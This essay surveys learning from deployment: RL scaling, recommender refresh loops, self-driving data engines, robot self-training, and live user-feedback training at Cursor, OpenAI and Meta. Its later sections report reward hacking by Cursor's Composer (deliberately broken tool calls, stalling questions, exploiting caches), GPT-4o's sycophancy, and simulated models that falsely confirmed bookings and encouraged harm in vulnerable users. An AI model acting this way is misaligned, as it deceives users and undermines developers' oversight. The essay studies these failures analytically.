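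This reply to Ord's argument is largely right, but the number of bits in a correction overstates its value. Most of the bits describe how the user phrased it, and the lesson may be as small as "use the other template". The user may also be wrong. The policy gradient can't use the text of a correction directly, because its only input from the outcome is the reward. To learn from the words, a developer needs another method, such as self-distillation, which trains the model towards what it would have written had it seen the correction first.

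### Would new experience raise the ceiling?

More signal could help a model reach the same final level sooner, or it could raise that level. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* separates these two effects in the equation for its S-curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\times\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_C is the pass rate at C. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

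Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.30, with a ceiling (A) of 0.61 and a steepness (B) of 2, both close to the values in the paper's best recipe. Its pass rate is 0.455 at C_mid, about 0.55 at twice that compute, and 0.59 at four times. At ten times C_mid it reaches 0.607, and more compute could add at most 0.003. A lower C_mid would let the model reach the same pass rate with less compute, but it would need a higher A to exceed 0.61.

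Several changes raised A. Calculating the model's final output at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches, longer rollouts and a larger model also raised it. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, including the order of the training tasks, mainly affected speed.

None of this directly tests the effect of new experience, because the equation assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. The main experiments repeatedly used about 52,000 maths problems for training and measured progress on 1,000 others from the same collection. The researchers left the effect of more training data to future work.

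In one paper, permanently dropping any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling on its performance. This hints that what a model practises on may affect how far it gets, and deployment would keep supplying fresh problems. But the gain came from removing problems rather than adding them, and the paper lists the choice and ordering of tasks among the things that mostly affect the speed of training.

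More sessions of a familiar kind would therefore probably help mainly by supplying fresh examples in place of repeated ones. Part of the ceiling seems to come from the model itself, given how much a larger one gained, and more experience would not remove that part.

Unfamiliar work is more promising. A is the ceiling on one kind of problem, so a model that has levelled off in competition maths may still have a lot to learn about insurance claims. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning improves the skills a developer chooses to train but generalises less widely than pretraining did. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing systems, in which training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, developers would gain most from the variety of work that users bring, including tasks that nobody thought to build an environment for. But rarer tasks would generate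 fewer verdicts.

A developer could test whether new experience moves the ceiling by training two copies of a model with the same amount of compute, one on the old tasks and the other on a mixture of old tasks and new ones from deployment, and then fitting a curve to each copy's results. The margin of error for the ceiling, A, is about 0.02, based on three repeated runs of the paper's recipe, so a larger difference between the two copies would be evidence that the new tasks had moved it.

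### Which sessions developers can use

Many requests are near-duplicates. If a thousand users ask for the same spreadsheet formula, the developer gets a thousand pieces of feedback on one small task, most of them favourable and so almost uninformative. Removing the duplicates is easy, but it could greatly reduce the supply of training signal.

Unclear outcomes are harder to deal with. A user who closes the window may have got what they wanted or given up. Someone who accepts a block of code may delete it ten minutes later. A company with its own product, like Cursor, can track what happens to that code. A developer that sells its model through an API sees the requests and answers, but often not what the customer does with the answers.

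The supply also depends on permission to use the data. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on data from business plans or the API by default. Google made the same promise to paying API customers, though it could use data from the free tier. OpenAI could train on consumers' ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out. Anthropic had not previously trained on most consumer chats, but in August 2025 it began asking users whether it could, with the setting on by default. If they agreed, it would keep their data for up to five years. Providers revise such terms often, and a change in a default setting could affect the supply more than a year of growth in traffic.

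Together these limits could remove nearly all sessions. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of sessions come from consumers, 70% of those consumers allow training, 20% of the remaining sessions have a clear outcome, and half of those are not duplicates. That leaves 2.8% of sessions. The same share of Google's estimated 11 trillion written tokens a day would still be about 300 billion tokens, or 30 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each.

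The bigger problem is that business contracts are most likely to exclude long agentic tasks inside companies, the work Patel most wants models to learn from. Consumer chats are easier to get permission for, but many have no outcome anyone could check. To train on the more valuable work, a developer would have to offer business customers something in return, such as a lower price or a model that improves only for them.

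## Recommender systems, self-driving fleets and robots that learn from use

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products and adverts people see online, have learned from deployment experience for more than a decade. Users accept or reject a recommendation within seconds by clicking or scrolling past, so these systems mostly avoid the unclear outcomes that make many chatbot sessions hard to learn from. Learning from deployment is harder for self-driving cars and robots, and in some ways they are better guides to how it will work for language model agents.

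### How recommenders keep up with their users

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) measured how quickly a click model goes out of date. Facebook's researchers trained a model on one day of data and tested it on the following days. Its predictions got worse as the gap grew, and training daily instead of weekly reduced the prediction error by about 1%, a worthwhile gain with 750 million people using Facebook every day. But combining decision trees with logistic regression reduced it by over 3%, and the researchers ranked fresh data below good input features and the right choice of model.

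ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, later shortened the delay from days to minutes. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a recommender that goes on training after release. It has two kinds of weights. Most of its several terabytes are a table with a row of numbers for each user, video or product. The rest form a neural network that every prediction shares. ByteDance first trains the model on historical data, and then runs this loop:

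1. **Record.** When the system shows someone an item, it logs the inputs behind that choice in one stream. Clicks, likes and purchases go into another.
2. **Join.** A program matches each action to the right inputs using a key unique to the request. It keeps recent inputs in memory and moves older ones to disk, since a purchase may come days later.
3. **Balance.** Most items get no click. The system trains on only a sample of these and corrects its predicted probabilities afterwards, because the sampling would otherwise make clicks look too common.
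4. **Train.** A training copy of the model learns from the new examples as they arrive.
5. **Refresh.** About once a minute, the training copy sends the rows that have changed to the copy that serves users. The shared network follows once a day, when traffic is lowest.

Sending only the changed rows makes the fast refresh practical. If 100,000 rows change in a minute and each holds 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the whole model.

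To find out how much the refresh interval matters, Liu and colleagues simulated the loop on a public dataset with a week of advert clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two into slices and tested the model on each slice before training on it. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one, which would be 50% for guessing.

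| Refresh interval | AUC with continued training | AUC without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Refreshing every five hours gave about two thirds of the largest gain. Shortening the interval to one hour added 0.12 points to the score, and shortening it further to 30 minutes added only 0.02.

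The difference was far bigger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. On each of seven days, the continuously trained version had an AUC 14–18% higher than a version trained in batches. Liu and colleagues do not report how old the batch version was, so it is unclear whether the benefit required updating within minutes or whether daily updates would have produced it too.

ByteDance also found that losing some recent updates barely reduces the system's quality. The company backs up the training copy only once a day. By its calculation, a model with 15 million daily users, spread over 1,000 machines, would lose one day of learning about roughly 15,000 users every ten days.

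### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Recommenders have since grown so large that sending the updates has become the bottleneck. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 10% of the embedding table in a ByteDance system changes within ten minutes. Kuaishou, another Chinese video company, has reported a table of 200 terabytes. Sending 10% of a table that size would take more than 26 minutes over a 100-gigabit network, so the next updates would be due before the first had arrived.

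Yu and colleagues propose training small corrections on the serving machines, whose processors are at most about 20% busy. In tests on recorded traffic, this improved accuracy by 0.04–0.24% over the best earlier methods. Companies care about such small gains because a 0.1% drop in accuracy can cost millions in revenue, according to studies that Yu and colleagues cite.

Kuaishou's recommender for live-stream adverts is an example of how current systems mix different speeds of learning. The products on offer and the scene on screen can change within minutes, so the system regularly recomputes the code that represents each advert. It alternates ordinary training on what users did with periods of reinforcement learning, in which the current model generates new recommendations and learns from a reward based on user behaviour and commercial value. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose this schedule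 in *TAGR* because continuous reinforcement learning can destabilise training.

Revenue rose by 16.1% compared with Kuaishou's previous system, but that system used a different kind of model, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of fresher feedback. A new design can bring gains without fresher feedback. In a test reported in *OneTrans* (2025), the new model raised orders per user in a home feed by 4.4% over the old one, though both had trained on the same year and a half of production data.

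Some large platforms still update daily. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes one whose live test covered millions of recommendations a day. The right update interval seems to depend on how quickly the items and the users' interests change, and on the resources needed to transfer the weights.

Frequent updates help recommenders mostly by keeping them current. When Yu and colleagues stopped updating a model, its accuracy fell quickly, then recovered sharply at the next update. If the updates had taught the model a new skill, that skill would not have disappeared within hours. Liu and colleagues contrast recommendation with language, saying that patterns in language barely change over centuries while a user's interests can shift within a minute. They overstate the stability of language, and the software and company procedures that an agent works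 with change faster than grammar. But few of these change every minute, so language models have much less to gain from very frequent updates.

### How Tesla and Waymo learn from their fleets

Self-driving cars record what happens on the road, and the company uses these recordings to train a new network in a data centre. Each car's weights stay fixed until it receives the next release.

Most driving is uneventful and teaches a trained network very little, so Tesla has to find the rare moments that are useful for training. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, explained the company's method, the "data engine", at a conference in 2021. Engineers write triggers, which are rules that make a car save a short clip in certain situations. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla had 221 triggers running on about a million cars. 42how points out that some triggers don't depend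 on what the driver does. For example, a car can save a clip when its radar and cameras disagree.

Tesla then labels the clips in its data centre, using human annotators, radar data and neural networks too slow to run in a car. The labelling software can also look at the whole clip, so if dust hides a truck for a second, it can work out where the truck must have been from the frames before and after. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) reports that Tesla collected and labelled 10,000 clips within a week, and estimates that people would have needed several months.

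After training on the labelled clips, the new network goes through silent testing, which Tesla calls shadow mode. As NVIDIA describes, the network runs in customers' cars beside the deployed system and makes predictions without controlling the car. The cars log its mistakes, and engineers adjust the triggers to collect similar cases, add them to the training data and retrain the network. Tesla went through seven rounds of this while developing a version that relied on cameras without radar, then released the network to control the cars.

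The resulting dataset held about a million ten-second clips, or roughly 2,800 hours of video. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would do that much driving in about four minutes. Tesla's advantage was therefore the range of situations its engineers could choose from, more than the amount of driving it could store.

Silent testing is safe because the new network's predictions do not affect where the car goes. For the same reason, it cannot show what would have happened if the network had been steering.

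Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published better evidence on how performance grows with data and compute. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models to watch five seconds of traffic and predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. This curve fitted the results:

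$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

L is the prediction error at the best model size for a given amount of compute, C. The fitted constants a and b set how fast the error falls (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor that more compute would not remove. Without the floor, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by the same percentage. The measured percentage cuts got smaller instead, and the curve with a floor fitted significantly better.

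Traffic may be unpredictable beyond some point, which would make the floor permanent. Baniodeh and colleagues think the floor more likely came from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the small amount of information the models received about each scene, all of which a company could improve.

They also estimated that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data.

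Better predictions led to better driving in simulation. A model failed a 30-second scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as compute increased, again levelling off towards a minimum.

Baniodeh and colleagues used only data from human safety drivers and deliberately left out miles that the cars drove themselves. The study shows that increasing driving data and compute together helps, but it does not test what a car can learn from its own mistakes.

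Waymo now relies heavily on mistakes made by its own driving system. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's driverless mileage far exceeds the human driving it once depended on, and describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the driving model practises in a simulator through reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, a separate model called the Critic searches logs from real roads for poor decisions. Waymo generates a better action for each one, trains the driving model on it and checks the result in simulation. Before releasing safety-relevant software, Waymo applies the twelve acceptance criteria described in its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

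Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a similar account but explains more about why the simulator has to react. In Waymo's simulator, the surrounding cars respond when the car brakes or swerves, whereas in a plain recording they move as they did on the day, whatever the new software does. A simulation from Waymo (2026) starts with a real event, a vehicle driving the wrong way, and continues with generated camera and laser images, which in effect turns the event into an environment that can be replayed.

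Waymo insists that no amount of simulation can replace driverless miles. This is plausible, but Waymo has an interest in the claim because it has more of those miles than almost anyone. Its posts don't measure how much each round of the outer loop improved the driving.

### Robots that improve from their own attempts

The clearest measurements of how much a system improves from its own attempts come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that controls two robot arms, using camera images and a written instruction as input. The model first learned each task from human demonstrations. Then the robots attempted the task many times, and in some attempts a human expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

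A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The model lost one point for every time step and received a large penalty for failing, so the best score came from finishing quickly. A second network, the value function V, learned to estimate the score still to come from what the robot could see. The two together show whether a stretch of N steps went better than expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

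Here r is the reward at each step, o is what the robot observes, and A is the advantage. Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts only 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction had been 80 more steps, the advantage would have been −30.

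Amin and colleagues labelled each action's advantage as positive or negative, always counting human corrections as positive, and trained the model on all the actions with the label as part of its input. When running the robot, they set the label to positive. This method, called RECAP, can learn from failures and from attempts by older versions of the model, so stored attempts stay useful after an update. When the researchers trained on the same data with a version of PPO, a common policy gradient method, the robot folded far fewer items per hour.

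They ran two rounds of data collection and training on three tasks:

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, with no human corrections | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, with no human corrections | 97% success |

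Box assembly became slower after the first round and improved only after the second. With T-shirts and shorts, the success rate rose above 90% in the first round, so the second round mostly made the robot faster.

Training robots on their own attempts produced some of its largest gains in making espresso and folding varied laundry, where it more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

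These are large improvements over learning from demonstrations alone, but they took a lot of human work. People had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and make corrections. At ten minutes each, the 1,920 box attempts would take 320 hours of robot time. Amin and colleagues retrained the model after collecting each batch of attempts, rather than updating it as the robots worked. They started each time from the original pretrained model because this helped to avoid drift.

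### Which of these a language model agent resembles

The systems differ in what they try to achieve, how they find out whether they succeeded, and what a mistake costs.

| | Recommenders | Self-driving fleets | Physical Intelligence's robots | Language model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Narrow, such as clicks or sales | Safe and smooth driving | Finishing one task quickly | Whatever the user asks for |
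| Feedback | Usually within seconds | Frequent data, but rare failures | A human verdict on each attempt | From an instant rejection to no clear result |
| Cost of a mistake | An ignored suggestion | Possibly a death | A spilled coffee or a wasted box | From a deleted line of code to a deleted database |
| Updates | Every few minutes to every day | Central retraining, testing and release | Retraining after each batch | Usually central retraining, testing and release |

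Code completion is the language model product most like a recommender, because feedback is instant and mistakes do little harm. The low risk also lets recommenders experiment by showing items whose appeal is uncertain.

ByteDance's one-minute refresh is a poor precedent for changing a language model's weights. It applies to the table, where learning about one video mostly changes that video's row. The shared network, the part most like a language model, gets new weights once a day. A language model has no separate row for each user or project, so an update meant for one can affect all the others. The closest equivalent to the table is probably a memory that stores notes about each user outside the weights.

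Agents that carry out long tasks have more in common with self-driving cars and robots than with recommender systems. They take many actions before anyone knows the result, their worst failures are rare, and a person sometimes has to take over. A user who rewrites an agent's code does much the same job as an expert who takes control of a robot arm. But the user hasn't agreed to grade hundreds of attempts, and may correct the work without telling the agent what was wrong.

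A car can't undo its mistakes. A Waymo executive told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that physical AI has no refresh button. An agent editing a copy of some code can mostly undo its mistakes by discarding the copy, but an agent that has sent an email or made a payment can't take it back, so it needs testing more like a car's.

Developers could partly borrow silent testing by having a new checkpoint read a recorded session and propose the next action without carrying it out. Once the checkpoint chooses a different action from the recorded one, the record no longer shows how the user or the software would have responded, just as a recording of traffic does not show how other drivers would have reacted. A developer can often rerun the software, but simulating a particular customer well is probably harder than simulating a car in the next lane.

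One way to tell whether updates give a system new abilities or just help it keep up with change is to stop them and see whether the benefit fades. For recommenders it fades quickly, so most of it came from keeping up with change. The robots' gains did not, because the robots became faster and more reliable even though shirts and boxes stayed the same between rounds. However, they were improving at tasks they could already partly do. Self-driving fleets probably gain some new abilities as they learn to handle situations they previously couldn't, but Tesla's and Waymo's accounts don't separate this from the effects of larger models and better simulation.

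Patel's forecast for language models also requires that experience in one kind of work make a model better at others. Physical Intelligence trained a specialist for each task and measured it on that task, so its results don't show whether this happens. A direct test would be to train one robot on its attempts at folding laundry and assembling boxes, then check whether it learns to make espresso from fewer attempts than a robot without that experience.

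## Reinforcement learning on live users' reactions

Cursor trains two of its models, Tab and Composer, on their users' reactions. Tab completes code, and Composer is an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor can release new weights for each model several times a day, and it has reported failures as well as gains.

### Tab and the value of showing nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If Tab is confident enough, the editor displays its suggested edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict what the programmer will do next. The editor should then show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting.

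Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), compare two ways to achieve this. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter that scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab not to produce bad suggestions.

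In Cursor's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model does better not to make the second suggestion. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions, without training Tab to state a probability. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to suggest further edits elsewhere in the code.

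The data has to be on-policy because the policy gradient is an average over the current model's outputs. Suppose Tab proposes a certain line half the time and users accept it 15% of the time. The average reward for that line is −0.10, so an update makes Tab propose it less often. If the updated model proposes it only one time in 50, it needs little further correction. But the line still appears in half of the old data, so training on that data again would keep lowering its probability. A developer can reweight old data to correct for the difference between the two models, but the estimates get noisier as the models diverge.

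Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions to it before the next update. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. If Tab's 400 million daily requests were spread evenly, roughly 25–33 million would arrive in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Most of the measured benefit is fewer interruptions. The figures give little evidence that Tab learned to predict edits it could not predict before.

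RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction of the method. Because GRPO needs several attempts at each request, the team used a simplified form of PPO, which limits how far each update can move the model. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The experiment shows that a model can learn from one verdict per request with this method, but it did not test whether programmers would like the result, because a language model stood in for the users and also graded the final test.

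*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion system at Tencent that learns from the code programmers finally wrote, since they don't always keep the completions they accept. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever code is then between them as the correct completion. A second language model trims this to a length that someone could check in seconds. Training on these completions raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%, and performance was still improving as the data grew.

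After a bad suggestion, Tab's reward only penalizes the model, whereas Echo gives it the correct code. Echo's data also stays useful after a model update, because the target comes from the programmer rather than an old version of the model. The drawback is that the model learns to imitate its users, and Silver and Sutton wanted experience to take models beyond imitation.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

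*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) extends live training to an agent, Cursor's Composer. Cursor still trains Composer mainly on simulated coding tasks. Live sessions add the person who directs the agent and judges its work, which is the hardest part to simulate.

In each cycle, the editor records billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint, including how they respond to it. Cursor converts these into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data is always on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Older data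 would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor reports these results from an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of the model, for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better test than whether the user accepts it, because the user has had time to find problems. But the gains in quality are small, and the largest change is in speed. Cursor gives no margins of error. It also doesn't say how many cycles produced the gains, so we can't tell whether a 2% improvement took one day of training, which would be impressive, or several months, which would be modest.

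*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports larger gains from user feedback. Training on the feedback in users' messages and behaviour improved results on five internal benchmarks for coding agents, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. These internal benchmark scores are not directly comparable with Cursor's measurements of live use.

### Two exploits, and whether users prevent cheating

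Composer found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets a reward of −1, and Composer would fail at a certain task four times in five. A real attempt gets −0.6 on average, but a broken tool call avoids the penalty because the example is removed from training. Training therefore made Composer less likely to attempt such tasks and more likely to make broken calls, until it was making them deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

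In the second exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lead to a penalty but a question could not. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

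Both exploits depended on a choice that carried no penalty. Tab learns to stay silent in the same way, because silence carries no penalty either. This suits Tab, since programmers often want no suggestion, but someone who asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't want it to avoid the task.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any step from collecting data to calculating the reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which helps reveal the flaw the model exploited.

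Cursor's own examples only weakly support this claim. Cursor discovered the needless questions through monitoring, while the reward kept encouraging them. Monitoring can also expose such problems in simulations. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache in one simulated task, and decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct missing code in another. Cursor's monitoring tools helped the company find and diagnose both cases. The Qwen team used a task-quality judge and behaviour monitoring to cut the rate at which its model solved simulated tasks by cheating from 28.6% to 0.6%.

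The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is false when a model exploits it. Still, live use provides evidence that a simulation doesn't. An agent that keeps avoiding edits will probably receive more dissatisfied follow-ups, whereas nobody complains when a model finds a leftover cache in a simulation. Real users can make visible cheating harder to sustain, provided the developer tracks measures outside the reward. They offer much less protection against behaviour that they like or cannot see. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful judges of whether a model has done what they wanted, but also concludes that no fixed reward remains effective as a model improves.

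### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that many users initially seemed to like but that the company withdrew within days. OpenAI rolled out the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

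The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The case is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of the increase in sycophancy they caused.

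OpenAI had run an A/B test of the model on a small number of users before release, and the results looked good. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so it was a poor check on whether the model deserved that approval. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users in the test had responded well.

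OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results looked good.

The quick rollback partly supports Cursor's claim, since feedback from the wider public helped expose the problem within three days. But the ratings used in training had encouraged the behaviour, so collecting more of them would not have been enough to correct it.

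### When only some users reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had produced more serious failures in simulation a year earlier. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative ratings. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual ratings and doesn't need two answers to the same request. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

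In one setting, the model was supposed to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to steer the user away from booking at all.

In another setting, users described personal problems as they might to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to use drugs or commit violence. When every user rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it. The researchers then reduced the share of these users to 2% and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

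This would barely show up in an average rating. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the approval rate among the 2% of users who are vulnerable from 50% to 90%. Overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

The safeguards worked unevenly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Another safeguard used a separate language model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the original model and the harmful ones.

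Williams and colleagues did not involve real users, and in their settings the harmful answers often earned the highest reward. They concede that a third setting, in which users asked whether to try something risky, was unrealistic. The study shows what this kind of training can produce if a few people reward harmful answers, but it does not estimate how many people would do so.

The best test with real users since then comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, so they trained a reward model, a network that predicts the reaction, on a million examples. They combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

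| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version trained with the most weight on hearts began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in consecutive answers. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

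The 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on the judgments of paid annotators, so it is only a rough measure of benefit. Still, helpfulness scores fell as hearts rose, and both changes were larger when hearts were given more weight. Hearts carry some information about satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week, though people can also return to a product because it flatters them.

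These results and the GPT-4o case show that training on approval can make a model worse in other respects. The failures with real users were milder than those in the simulations. The simulations also produced harmful behaviour aimed at a small group of users. Neither company reports looking for this, so that result remains largely untested in live products.

### Rewards inferred from ordinary conversation

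Few people click on a thumb or a heart, but many respond to an answer in their next message. Two groups have tried to extract rewards from these messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, but they disagree about how much feedback it contains. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025), a study from Meta, found feedback in 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of follow-ups. Most of the difference probably comes from the Meta study's broader definition of feedback, which includes messages that only refine or clarify a request.

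The Meta researchers used the messages in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites the disappointing answer using the user's follow-up. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to make the rewrite more likely than the original. The second is for requests that received no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst, taking into account a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations.

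OpenAI's o3 model judged the trained model's answers against ChatGPT's originals. Training on rewrites that used the user's feedback raised the rate at which o3 preferred the model's answers from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without the feedback raised it to 46.3%. The feedback therefore added about 6 of the 20 points, and the rest came from practice on real requests. In a separate comparison, ten people preferred the two trained models' answers to the original model's about 73% of the time.

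The rewrites improved the result by 23.4 points when another model had filtered the raw feedback, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that experiment used simulated users who pointed out mistakes in mathematical solutions.

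The users in the study's data were reacting to ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers later replaced with ones generated by Llama. The researchers expect larger gains from a deployed model that learns from its own conversations, but they did not test this.

Peng and colleagues instead trained a reward model that can judge new answers. A language model sorted follow-ups by satisfaction, and after removing the unclear cases they had 186,000 examples on a scale from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model estimates the probability that an answer's rating, y, is above each of the first three levels, and adds them up:

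$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6.

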